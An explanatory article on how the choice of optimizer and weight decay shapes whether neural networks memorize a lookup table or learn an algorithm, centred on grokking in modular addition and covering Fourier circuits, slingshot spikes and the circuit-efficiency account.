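# How the choice of optimizer affects whether a neural network learns an algorithm or memorizes a lookup table

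## What is the difference between a learned algorithm and a memorized table?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a procedure called the optimizer, or update rule, changes the weights until the network reproduces the answers in a set of examples. Usually many different settings of the weights reproduce the same answers. Some amount to a lookup table, which returns the stored answer for each example and fails on everything else. Others carry out an algorithm, a reusable procedure that also gives the right answer outside the examples. The choice of optimizer can influence which of these the network learns. Researchers study this mostly on small arithmetic tasks, because there they can list every possible case and examine how the trained network computes its answers.

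### How training changes the weights

Training starts from random weights. The network receives a question and produces a score, or logit, for every possible answer. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the loss measures how badly the probabilities fit the correct answers. The most common loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct answer, averaged over the examples. It is 0 when the network puts all the probability on the correct answer, and about 4.6 when it spreads the probability evenly over 97 possible answers.

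The gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases. Moving the weights slightly against the gradient therefore lowers the loss. Each such move is a step, and one pass through all the training examples is an epoch. Experimenters also keep some examples out of training, and the held-out accuracy is the share of these that the network answers correctly.

The simplest update rule is gradient descent:

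θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α gₜ

Here θ stands for all the weights together, t for the number of the step, gₜ for the gradient of the loss at the current weights, and α for the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the length of the step. When the gradient comes from a random batch of examples and not from the whole training set, the method goes by the name of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Momentum adds a memory, m, of earlier moves:

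mₜ = β mₜ₋₁ + α gₜ

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − mₜ

The factor β, often 0.9, sets how much of the previous step carries over into the next. At 0.9, steps under a constant gradient grow to ten times the length they would have in plain gradient descent, while a gradient that changes sign at every step largely cancels itself out.

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced a rule that also adapts the step to each weight separately. AdamW, the variant that Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) proposed in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, adds weight decay, a steady shrinking of the weights:

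mₜ = β₁ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) gₜ

vₜ = β₂ vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) gₜ²

m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε) − α λ θₜ₋₁

In these formulas, m is a running average of the gradient and v is a running average of its square. The constants β₁ and β₂ (0.9 and 0.999 by default) set how far back the averages reach. The versions with hats correct for both averages starting at zero. ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and λ is the strength of the decay. Because of the division by √v̂ₜ, a weight with a steady gradient of 10 and one with a steady gradient of 0.001 both move by about α per step.

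The decay is called decoupled because its term is outside that division. An older method adds λθ to the gradient before Adam's rescaling, and Loshchilov and Hutter pointed out that the rescaling then weakens the decay for weights with large gradients. Their formula leaves the learning rate out of the decay term. The version above multiplies the two, which *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives as the form in general use. With α = 0.001 and λ = 1, values common in the experiments below, each step removes a thousandth of each weight, and a weight with no gradient to offset the decay shrinks to 37% of its size in 1,000 steps.

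### Addition modulo 97

The standard test case is addition modulo 97. The two numbers run from 0 to 96, and if their sum is 97 or more, one subtracts 97, much as a clock starts again after 12. So 90 + 10 gives 3. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible questions. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 12 and 13 are neighbors.

Suppose training uses 40% of the questions, or about 3,764. A table of those answers fits the training data perfectly but has no entries for the other 5,645 questions, where a blind guess is right about once in 97 tries.

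Because the order of the numbers does not matter in addition, a table that holds 5 + 3 can also answer 3 + 5 if it can be read both ways. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained a network on 1,882 of the 9,409 pairs, or 20%. The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly, while held-out accuracy stayed at 19.9% for thousands of steps. That is close to the share of held-out pairs whose mirror image was in the training set. Chance would be about 1%, although the paper describes 19.9% as near chance. The network sums the internal vectors for the two numbers before doing anything else, so it cannot distinguish their order.

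The same thing happens in networks without that built-in symmetry. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on addition and on division. While the transformer appeared to be memorizing addition, its held-out accuracy matched the share of questions that a two-way table could answer. For division, where order matters, it was near zero. So a network in its "memorizing" phase may already use a small piece of general structure.

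*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined this phase more closely, using modulus 23 and training on three quarters of the pairs. The network first fitted the pairs that appeared in the training set in both orders, while its accuracy on training pairs that appeared in only one order dropped to zero. It fitted those pairs later. By the end of the phase, it was right on every training pair and its reverse, but wrong on pairs that weren't in the training set in either order.

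### Adding numbers by adding angles

Networks learn to do this task by placing the numbers on a circle, which is not the method taught in schools. For a modulus P and a whole-number frequency k, each number a becomes the angle 2πka/P. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. The network doesn't need a separate step to subtract P, because subtracting P changes the angle by k full turns, which lead back to the same point.

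A network has no protractor, but it can store the sine and cosine of each angle. Writing w for 2πk/P, two school identities give the sine and cosine of the combined angle:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The network then scores each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)). This score reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when c equals a + b modulo P.

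For 6 + 3 modulo 7 with k = 1, one unit is 360/7, or about 51.43 degrees, so 6 lies at 308.57 degrees and 3 at 154.29. Their cosines are 0.623 and −0.901, and their sines are −0.782 and 0.434. The angle-addition identities give (0.623)(−0.901) − (−0.782)(0.434) = −0.22 for the cosine of the sum and 0.97 for the sine. These are the cosine and sine of 102.86 degrees, which is two units, so the answer is 2. This matches ordinary arithmetic, since 9 − 7 = 2.

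With one frequency the neighbors 1 and 3 still score 0.62. Further frequencies separate the right answer from the rest:

| Candidate answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 only | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 1 and 2 | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| k = 1, 2 and 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

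Combining several waves matters more with modulus 97, because a single slow wave gives the nearest wrong answer a score of 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer's score of 1. Mathematicians call splitting a pattern into such waves a Fourier transform, hence the name Fourier algorithm. It counts as an algorithm here because the network uses the same position on the circle for 6 in every sum that contains a 6, including sums that were not in the training data.

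Real networks do this imperfectly. In the two-layer network of He and colleagues, each of the 512 neurons (the units that make up a layer) holds a wave of one frequency, and the network reaches its answer by something like a majority vote. An idealized version of that vote also produces false peaks at twice each input, half as high as the peak at the correct answer. For 6 + 3, the false peaks would be at 6 + 6 and 3 + 3.

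*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains why the patterns are waves by deriving them from the training data. Each row of the addition table is the row above it shifted by one place, and shifting a wave by one place changes only its starting angle. Near the start of training, when the weights are small, each frequency therefore grows almost independently of the others. He and colleagues prove that within a neuron, the frequency with the largest and best-aligned starting values outgrows the others, so the random initial weights determine which frequency each neuron ends up with.

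### The discovery of grokking

In the 2022 OpenAI paper *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues reported that a network can move from the table to the algorithm long after it has fitted the training data. In their best-known run, they trained a small transformer with about 400,000 weights on half of all questions in division modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Held-out accuracy barely improved before step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000, a late rise they named grokking. They used Adam without weight decay for that run to show how late the change can come. In other experiments, they found that weight decay helped generalization most.

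The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. When networks learned to compose rearrangements of five objects from 25 to 30% of the table, removing one more percentage point of the table from the training data lengthened the median time to reach 99% held-out accuracy by 40 to 50%. On some operations, the networks never went from memorizing to generalizing. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, for example, they only memorized, even with 95% of the table for training and 100,000 steps. That formula is itself a short procedure, so training does not always find an algorithm even when one exists.

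Later work has repeated the basic result many times, but the result varies a good deal from run to run. In Manir and Rupa's main example, training accuracy reached 100% at step 1,000 and held-out accuracy passed 99% at step 33,000. They trained the same kind of network from four other random starts. Three of those runs passed 99% held-out accuracy at steps 22,000, 28,000 and 212,000, and the fourth had not done so within 400,000 steps.

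Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of some networks and found the numbers arranged in a circle, but they did not work out the computation. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked it out for a one-layer transformer in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained the transformer with AdamW on 30% of the sums modulo 113 and found that it used the Fourier algorithm, with five of the 56 possible frequencies. Periodic weights alone would have been weak evidence for this, so they also deleted parts of the network's output. Deleting any of the five frequencies raised the loss markedly, while deleting everything else lowered it by 70%.

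Once Nanda and colleagues knew the finished circuit, the set of neurons and weights that performs the computation, they could look for it in earlier snapshots of the network. In one test, they removed the circuit's five frequencies and recorded the loss on the training data. Up to epoch 1,400, this loss fell along with the ordinary training loss, so the network was fitting its examples without the Fourier circuit. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400 it rose, while the ordinary training loss and the held-out loss both stayed flat. The network was relying more and more on the circuit to answer the training questions, but its held-out performance had not yet improved. Held-out accuracy jumped only after the remains of the table disappeared, between epochs 9,400 and 14,000. Nanda and colleagues attribute this cleanup to weight decay.

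The sudden rise in accuracy was thus the late, visible part of a gradual change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, describes grokking as the controlled setting where researchers have demonstrated this kind of tracking most completely. But researchers have to understand the final network before they can measure progress toward it, and Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come.

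### What held-out accuracy can and cannot show

*A Survey on Grokking* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026) defines a memorizing solution as one with low loss on the training data but much higher loss on the whole task, and a generalizing solution as one with low loss on the whole task. These definitions describe only a network's behavior, but they are quite informative for modular addition because experimenters can test every pair left out of training. A network that answers all of those pairs correctly must contain more than a table of its training answers.

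High held-out accuracy does not identify the algorithm, though. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's language model, adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit. When a user asks how it got 95, its answer describes carrying the 1, so the model's explanation does not identify the algorithm either. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that another language model, Llama-3.1-8B, handles sums about hours, days and months by ordinary addition and then reduces the result to the cycle of 7, 12 or 24, whereas the small networks do both steps at once.

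A periodic pattern inside a network is also not enough to show that it learned an algorithm. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared language models trained on the same text and found waves of period 10 in the vectors that all of them used to represent numbers. A simple classifier could read a number's remainder after division by 10 from a transformer's vectors. It did no better than chance on the vectors of an LSTM, an older type of network, although the LSTM's waves were stronger. Fu, Zhou and colleagues count Nanda and colleagues' study among those that inferred too much from such patterns. This criticism applies less to the deletion experiments, which tested what the waves do.

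Held-out accuracy also cannot show whether a network still has a memorized table alongside the algorithm. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) gave 35% of the training sums random, mostly false answers. No rule yields those answers, so a network that reproduces them must have stored them. Without weight decay, their network reached nearly 100% accuracy on the held-out sums and also reproduced the false answers, using different neurons for each. When the researchers removed the least periodic neurons first, the network stopped reproducing the false answers and held-out accuracy remained high. Removing the most periodic neurons first had the opposite effect.

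Merrill and colleagues found a similar division within networks trained on another task, sparse parity. The input is a row of 40 entries, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of three entries whose positions the network must learn. At first, a dense subnetwork spread over much of the layer of 1,000 neurons determined the predictions and generalized poorly. Around the time of grokking, a few neurons grew rapidly while most others shrank, and eventually 6 or 8 neurons were enough to reproduce the full network's predictions. Merrill and colleagues speculate that these neurons implement a known construction, which in its standard form has one neuron for each of the eight combinations of three signs. If so, the general solution is itself a very small table over the three relevant inputs.

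Changing the strength of weight decay can shift the balance between rule and table. Wang and colleagues trained a two-layer network on 80% of all modular sums, a tenth of them with random answers, at four strengths of weight decay, keeping the network design and the proportion of random answers fixed. Without weight decay, the network memorized all the training answers and got no held-out sum right, unlike Doshi and colleagues' network, which had a different activation function and loss. At 0.0001, it learned the rule and also memorized the random answers. At 0.0005, it learned the rule without memorizing the random answers, and at 0.001, training failed to converge.

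## Why can the update rule change the solution when data and network stay the same?

Different settings of the weights can fit the same training data, some by storing a lookup table and others by implementing an algorithm. The gradient is close to zero at all of them, and the training loss does not favor one over another. The setting that training reaches depends on where the weights started and on how the optimizer turned each gradient into a step.

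### An example with 101 weights

Suppose there are 100 training examples and the correct answer to each is 1. The model has a separate weight wᵢ for each example and one weight s that all examples share. Its answer to example i is wᵢ + s, and the loss is

L = ½ Σ (wᵢ + s − 1)²

The separate weights work like a lookup table and the shared weight works like a rule. For an example outside the training set, the separate weight is still 0 because training never changed it, so the model outputs s. Every setting with wᵢ = 1 − s fits the training data perfectly, from the pure table (s = 0) to the pure rule (s = 1).

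All weights start at 0, so at every step the model makes the same error on all 100 examples. Raising one wᵢ reduces the error on one example, while raising s reduces it on all of them, so the gradient for s is 100 times as large. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, which keeps s at 100 times each wᵢ until the two add up to 1. Training ends at s = 100/101 and wᵢ = 1/101, and the model outputs about 0.99 on an unseen example.

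If sign descent replaces gradient descent, every weight moves by the same amount, because the update uses only the sign of each weight's gradient. Sign descent is a simple stand-in for Adam, which also moves different weights by nearly equal amounts. With sign descent, s and the wᵢ rise together and each stop at ½. The training loss is again exactly zero, but the model outputs 0.5 on an unseen example.

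Weight decay can change this result, depending on where it enters the formula. If a small decay acts outside the rescaling, as in AdamW, the gradient step still moves all the weights by equal amounts and the decay shrinks them in equal proportion, so s and wᵢ stay equal. If the decay term is added to the gradient before the sign is taken, it matters once the fit is nearly perfect and the loss gradient is tiny. The decay then outweighs the gradient for each wᵢ but not for s, so s grows and the wᵢ shrink until the model again outputs about 0.99. Real networks are more complicated, and the transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained with AdamW did learn the algorithm.

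### Steepest descent depends on how one measures a step

Gradient descent and sign descent both take the steepest way down, but they measure the length of a step differently. For a gradient g, a steepest-descent rule chooses the step Δ that minimizes

g · Δ + ‖Δ‖² / (2α)

The first term is the expected change in the loss, and the second is a penalty on the length of the step, measured by the norm ‖Δ‖. With the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squares, the best step is −αg, which is gradient descent. The infinity norm is the size of the largest single change. Once one weight has moved by 0.01, moving all the others by 0.01 does not increase the penalty, so the best step moves every weight the same distance.

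*Old Optimizer, New Norm* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024) showed that several popular optimizers fit this scheme without their running averages. Adam then divides each weight's gradient by its absolute value, leaving only the sign. The paper also covers norms for whole weight matrices. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches its input in different directions.

| What counts as the length of a step | The step that results | Name | Related optimizer |
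|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of the sum of squared changes | Proportional to the gradient | Gradient descent | SGD |
| Largest change in any single weight | Equally large for every weight | Sign descent | Adam |
| Largest singular value of the matrix of changes | Equally large in every direction of the matrix | Spectral descent | Shampoo |

Muon, the subject of a later section, also takes steps of the spectral kind.

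In the 101-weight example, each rule ends at the perfect fit that is smallest in its own norm. Gradient descent's solution has a Euclidean norm of 0.995, against 5.02 for sign descent, while sign descent's largest weight is 0.5, against 0.99 for gradient descent. This match is partly luck. In *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied linear models and obtained a precise general result for steepest descent only with logistic-type losses, such as cross-entropy. No finite weights bring such a loss to zero, so the weights keep growing after the model has fitted the data, and the result describes the direction in which they grow. Among weights of a given length, measured in the rule's own norm, that direction gives the largest margin, which is the lead of the correct answer over the wrong ones. Gunasekar and colleagues also found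 that changing a setting of an algorithm can change its bias.

*Flavors of Margin* (2024) extends the result to homogeneous neural networks, in which multiplying all weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. The conclusion is weaker for these networks, because the final direction satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin but may not achieve it. These theorems describe the limit of endless training with tiny steps. In practice, Adam stops resembling sign descent when its gradients fall far below the constant ε in its denominator, because dividing by ε makes each step proportional to the gradient again.

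### The case for choosing optimizers by the solutions they find

In the position paper *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that the field judges optimizers almost entirely by speed. This habit comes from convex problems, where every method reaches an equally good minimum, but neural networks have many different minima. The architecture determines which functions a network can represent, and the optimizer further limits which of them training can reach. For example, a recurrent network can in theory carry out any computation, but the weights for some computations may lie beyond regions where the gradient almost vanishes, so gradient-based training never reaches them.

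To study forgetting, they trained a small network on three versions of the MNIST handwritten digits in turn, each with the pixels shuffled differently, using SGD, AdamW or Shampoo. In each trial, all three optimizers started from the same weights. Averaged over ten trials, the Shampoo networks did best on the three tasks together because they forgot less of the earlier ones. Their internal representations also occupied fewer dimensions. In another test, they trained the network on the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. After training with Adam, it was accurate only on the last pair, and lowering the learning rate did not help. With Shampoo, it kept some accuracy on earlier pairs.

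The proposed explanation is that Adam adjusts the step for each weight separately, while Shampoo also accounts for how changing one weight alters the gradient of another. Because gradient descent and Adam ignore these interactions, they would make unnecessary weight changes that disturb what the network has already stored. The experiments fit this explanation but do not separate this effect from that of the optimizers' settings, which Pascanu and colleagues tuned separately for each optimizer.

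Pascanu and colleagues also describe how to design an optimizer for a particular kind of solution. If the update rule multiplies each weight's gradient by a power of that weight's size, small weights hardly move, and training ends with many weights close enough to zero to delete. An earlier method achieved the same effect by rewriting the network's weights as powers of other numbers. They accept that redesigning the network may often achieve the same result as redesigning the optimizer, but argue that changing the optimizer can be easier, especially for a large model that already exists.

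The paper gives addition as an example of a task where one would want the network to learn the algorithm and not a shortcut that works only in a limited range. It reports no experiment on which of the two a network learns.

### The slingshot effect

Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) seemed to find direct evidence that adaptive optimizers favor the algorithm. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, they trained a small transformer on modular division using Adam without weight decay. The network fitted the training data by about step 300, but held-out accuracy began to improve only after step 100,000. In the meantime, training went through cycles in which the last layer's weights grew rapidly while the features computed by the earlier layers hardly changed. Then the training loss spiked, the weights stopped growing, and the features changed quickly. Held-out accuracy typically jumped at these moments.

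Thilak and colleagues called this cycle the slingshot effect. They saw it with Adam, AdamW and RMSProp, a relative of Adam without momentum, but never with SGD or with Adagrad, which keeps a sum of squared gradients that never shrinks. Raising Adam's ε to 0.00001 removed the slingshots, and the network showed no sign of generalizing even after 500,000 steps. They concluded that, without explicit regularization, grokking happens almost exclusively at the onset of a slingshot.

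Later work traced the spikes to rounding. In the usual 32-bit number format, adding anything below about 0.00000006 to 1 gives exactly 1. The standard softmax code performs such an addition once the correct answer's logit leads the others by about 16.6. The gradient for the correct answer then rounds to zero, while the gradients for the wrong answers stay slightly above zero. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) call this softmax collapse in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*. They still thought slingshots might help a network escape this state, and did not settle what causes slingshots.

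Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) answered that question in *Grokking or Glitching?* by computing the loss in 64-bit numbers and leaving everything else unchanged. The spikes disappeared. Without this change, Adam's running average of squared gradients shrinks while the gradient for the correct answer is zero. When the lead of some examples drops below the threshold, their gradient returns, and Adam divides it by a number close to zero. The resulting step is typically about 50 times as large as the one before. This also fits the absence of slingshots with Adagrad, whose denominator cannot shrink.

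Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, rewrote the formula to avoid the rounding and compared training with and without the fix. On addition modulo 31 with weight decay, the standard version reached 94% held-out accuracy on average, while the fixed version reached 100% and grokked faster in all five runs. On a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay, a single spike around step 1,250 cut the standard version's held-out accuracy from 61% to 23%. With the fix, accuracy continued to rise to 85%.

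According to Barron and colleagues, spikes can still help networks that are trained without weight decay and rescale their internal values to a standard size just before the output layer. In these networks, larger weights before the rescaling don't change the output, but they make each later step smaller relative to the weights. A spike enlarges the weights, so it acts like an accidental cut in the learning rate. The benefit that Thilak and colleagues saw was therefore real in their setting, but it came from combining Adam with 32-bit rounding and no weight decay. Nanda and colleagues had already shown that grokking can occur without slingshots.

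### Do networks need the noise of an adaptive optimizer?

Acharya and Dhakal (2026), in *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition*, give the instability of Adam a more central part. Their argument starts from a standard limit on the size of a step. In a valley whose curvature is h, gradient descent with learning rate α overshoots by more each time if αh is above 2. For AdamW the effective learning rate is α/(√v + ε), so it can settle in a valley only if

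h < (2/α)(√v + ε)

They propose that the table lies in a broad, flat valley and the algorithm in a narrow, sharply curved one. At first √v is small, so AdamW's steps are too long for the network to stay in the narrow valley. As the gradients fluctuate, √v grows and the steps become shorter, until the network can settle there. For addition modulo 41, they measured a curvature 721 times the highest at which AdamW could stay in a valley at the start of training. However, they computed that limit from ε alone, which treats √v as zero. The early gradients are not zero, so the true limit is higher and the gap is smaller.

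They also claim that the noise must point in particular directions. They trained networks using SGD with random noise of equal strength in all directions, for up to a million steps. None generalized perfectly, but with a suitable amount of noise, held-out accuracy reached about 60 to 80%, which was far above chance and better than without noise. This comparison replaced both AdamW's scaling of individual weights and its source of variation, so we cannot tell from it which change made the difference. It is also unclear how much noise the AdamW runs had, because they used the whole training set at every step, which removes the randomness from sampling batches.

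The delay in these experiments also depended on the modulus. It was longest at 41 and disappeared at 67 and above. Acharya and Dhakal attribute this to the size of the table, which grows with the square of the modulus. But Power and colleagues saw some of their longest delays at modulus 97, so the pattern does not hold for all networks and training settings.

### Which learning rules lead to grokking

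A broader comparison gives reason to doubt that adaptive noise plays a special role. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on addition modulo 31, holding out 40% of the pairs. They varied the whole learning rule, meaning both the method that computes a learning signal for each weight and the optimizer that turns that signal into a step. They counted a run as grokking if held-out accuracy passed 95% at least 500 epochs after the network fit the training set.

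With backpropagation, the standard way of computing the gradient, the network grokked under all nine optimizers in the main comparison, though the number of neurons that carried the algorithm differed. The delay was 1,300 to 1,550 epochs with Adam, 500 to 650 with LARS and more than 12,000 with Shampoo. Most of the optimizers ran at one shared learning rate, so these delays don't reliably show which is fastest. The LARS result bears on the noise account because LARS multiplies the gradient of a whole layer by a single factor, so it cannot strengthen or weaken noise in particular directions within a layer. The network still grokked with LARS.

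With three other learning signals, the network fitted the training set, but its held-out accuracy stayed near zero for 15,000 epochs. Two of them, feedback alignment and its variant direct feedback alignment, send errors back through fixed random matrices instead of the network's own weights. The third, sign-SGD, uses only the sign of each gradient. Sager and colleagues also built three artificial signals by adding a random component at right angles to the gradient. The network grokked when they redrew this component at every step, or kept its direction but let it fade as the loss fell. It did not grok when they kept both the direction and the strength fixed.

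To explain the split, they measured the length, q, of the part of the weight vector that lies along directions the training outputs don't depend on, at least to a first approximation for small changes to the weights. In the 101-weight example, there is one such direction, which raises s and lowers every wᵢ by the same amount. In that example, q is 0 for the gradient descent solution and 4.9 for the sign descent solution.

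The loss gradient never points along these directions, because moving along them does not change the training outputs. Weight decay therefore shrinks this leftover weight unopposed, provided that the learning signal really is the loss gradient. A signal that differs from the gradient can keep pushing weight into these directions and hold it there. The measurements agree with this:

| Learning signal, passed to Adam | q at epoch 300 | q at the end | Outcome |
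|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient plus fresh random component | 15.4 | 5.3 | Groks |
| Gradient (backpropagation) | 14.3 | 5.9 | Groks |
| Gradient plus fading component | 21.9 | 6.6 | Groks |
| Gradient, made equally large for every neuron | 14.5 | 7.2 | Groks |
| Deep feedback control | 11.7 | 8.5 | Groks |
| Direct feedback alignment | 27.8 | 26.3 | Memorizes |
| Feedback alignment | 28.5 | 26.6 | Memorizes |
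| Gradient plus fixed component | 48.9 | 51.8 | Memorizes |
| Sign-SGD | 49.1 | 134.7 | Memorizes |

Each figure is a mean over three runs, and q was 29.9 before training. In deep feedback control, a controller nudges the network toward the right output and each layer learns from the correction. At epoch 300, all 27 runs had perfect training accuracy and zero held-out accuracy, but q already separated the runs that would later grok from the rest, which the total weight norm did not.

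Lion, one of the nine optimizers, also reduces its update to signs, but unlike sign-SGD it produced grokking within 700 epochs. In these experiments, Lion added weight decay before taking the sign, whereas sign-SGD added it afterward. The same difference moved the shared weight from 0.5 to 0.99 in the 101-weight example, and it is a likely reason for the different results here. A signal of fixed size does not shrink once the network has fitted its data, so a weak decay term added to it cannot outweigh it.

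However, q might only indicate which learning signal was used, rather than predict grokking, because every signal in the table grokked in either all of its runs or none. Sager and colleagues tested this by varying one setting at a time within a rule, with five runs per setting. With ordinary backpropagation and a weight decay of 0.0001, all five runs grokked even though q at epoch 300 was 31.3, higher than in some of the memorizing runs above. Without weight decay, none of the five generalized. They then took the signal that has a fixed component and moved it closer to the true gradient in steps. Mean held-out accuracy rose from 0 to 98% and q fell, but no threshold on q separated the runs that met the grokking criterion from those that didn't.

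### How much does the starting point decide?

The starting weights can matter as much as the update rule. If each wᵢ in the 101-weight example starts at 0.5 and s starts at 0, half of every answer is already in the table. Gradient descent then ends at s = 0.495, which is no better than sign descent does when all the weights start at zero. Without weight decay, nothing in the training loss removes the part of the table that was there at the start.

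Mingard and colleagues, among others, found that networks with random weights already tend to compute simple functions, and argued that this largely explains why trained networks generalize. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested how much the starting weights still affect a network after training. They trained an image classifier, ResNet-9, on the CIFAR-10 photographs, scaled the random starting weights by factors from 0.1 to 2.5, and repeated each setting ten times.

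With SGD at a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128 images, training accuracy was above 99.5% for every size of starting weights, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% with the smallest starting weights to 58.6% with the largest. With Adam, AdamW and Muon at the same learning rate, test accuracy varied by only 4 to 5 percentage points. Weight decay does not explain Adam's smaller variation, because Adam had no weight decay in these runs.

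Training the SGD networks for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 left the spread almost unchanged. Das and colleagues explain this with a model that has only two weights, a and b, and outputs abx for an input x. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² constant, so the final weights always depend on the initial ones. By their estimate, the randomness of SGD removes this dependence at a rate proportional to the square of the learning rate, while Adam's rescaling removes it at a rate proportional to the learning rate, which makes SGD far slower at a learning rate of 0.001.

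SGD can be much less sensitive to its starting weights under other training settings. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a strong penalty on large weights, the spread shrank to 0.3 points. With a standard, well-tuned recipe that included momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images, the spread was zero and test accuracy reached 94.2%, the highest in the study. How much the starting weights matter therefore depends on the whole training recipe, not just the optimizer.

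This is strong evidence that the overall size of the starting weights does not decide which solution the network learns. It does not cover other features of a random start, and image classification offers no clear choice between a lookup table and an algorithm. On modular addition, the random start still has some effect even with weight decay. He and colleagues showed that it determines which frequencies the neurons adopt, and in Manir and Rupa's runs it changed the time to generalize by a factor of almost ten. In Sager and colleagues' experiments, runs that differed only in their random seed had different outcomes when the learning signal was close to the boundary between memorizing and grokking. Away from that boundary, the learning rule gave the same outcome in every run.

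## How does weight decay move a network from the table to the algorithm?

Weight decay shrinks every weight at every step, so a weight stays large only if the training loss keeps pushing it back up. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that this favors the algorithm, because the algorithm needs smaller weights than the table to give equally confident answers.

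### The efficiency argument

The argument starts once the network has fitted its training data. The correct answers now have the highest logits, and multiplying all the logits by a number above 1 makes the network more confident and lowers the cross-entropy further. Larger logits need larger weights, which decay opposes. In plain gradient descent, decay of strength λ has the same effect as a penalty in the loss:

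total loss = cross-entropy + (λ/2) ‖θ‖²

Here ‖θ‖ is the weight norm, in the Euclidean sense. Training settles where the benefit of larger logits balances the cost of larger weights.

Suppose the network contains both a table and an algorithm that answer the training questions correctly. Their logits add up, so training can strengthen one and weaken the other without changing the training answers. Varma and colleagues call a circuit more efficient if it produces the same logits with a smaller weight norm. Shifting strength to the more efficient circuit lowers the weight penalty without changing the cross-entropy, so gradient descent on the total loss makes that shift. It happens late because the network learns the table faster than the algorithm.

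A simulation tested this reasoning with two fixed sets of answers, one right everywhere and one right only on the training data, and gradient descent adjusted the strength of each. When the general set was more efficient but slower to learn, held-out loss fell late, as in grokking. When the general set was less efficient, held-out loss never fell. When both sets were equally fast to learn, the delay disappeared.

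In the 101-weight example, every exact fit has wᵢ = 1 − s, so its squared norm is 100(1 − s)² + s². This is 100 for the pure table and 1 for the pure rule. The minimum, about 0.99, is at s = 100/101, where the table still supplies about a hundredth of each answer. Squaring makes the penalty on such small weights so slight that removing them completely would add more to s² than it would subtract from the table's term.

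Whether any of the table remains depends on how fast a circuit's output grows with its weights. Suppose multiplying a circuit's weights by c multiplies its output by c^κ. Varma and colleagues prove that if κ is below 2, the optimum includes some of every circuit and more of the efficient ones, while if κ is 2 or more, only the most efficient circuit remains. The 101-weight model has κ = 1, and in a simple network without constant terms, κ is the number of layers. The proof assumes that the circuits use separate weights and give identical logits on the training data.

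### The critical dataset size

The table needs a new entry for each training example, but the algorithm covers new examples without any addition. As the training set grows, the table therefore becomes less efficient, while the algorithm's efficiency stays the same. Below some number of examples, called the critical dataset size, the table should be more efficient than the algorithm.

The 101-weight example shows this if the shared weight counts for only a fifth, so that the output is wᵢ + s/5. The pure rule then needs s = 5 and has a squared norm of 25, however many examples there are, while the pure table has a squared norm of n for n examples. In the exact fit with the smallest norm, the rule supplies n/(n + 25) of each answer, which is 80% with 100 examples, 50% with 25 and 29% with 10. This fraction does not depend on the strength of decay. Varma and colleagues likewise predicted that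 stronger decay would speed up the shift without changing the critical size.

They tested the predictions on addition modulo 113 with one-layer transformers and AdamW. They trained on random answers to get networks that only memorize. To get networks that only use the algorithm, they trained on large parts of the addition table and kept the networks whose logits came almost entirely from the Fourier waves. For logits of a given size, the memorizing networks needed a larger weight norm when they had more examples to store, while the norm of the algorithmic networks did not depend on the number of examples. But random initialization made a large difference, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than some algorithmic ones.

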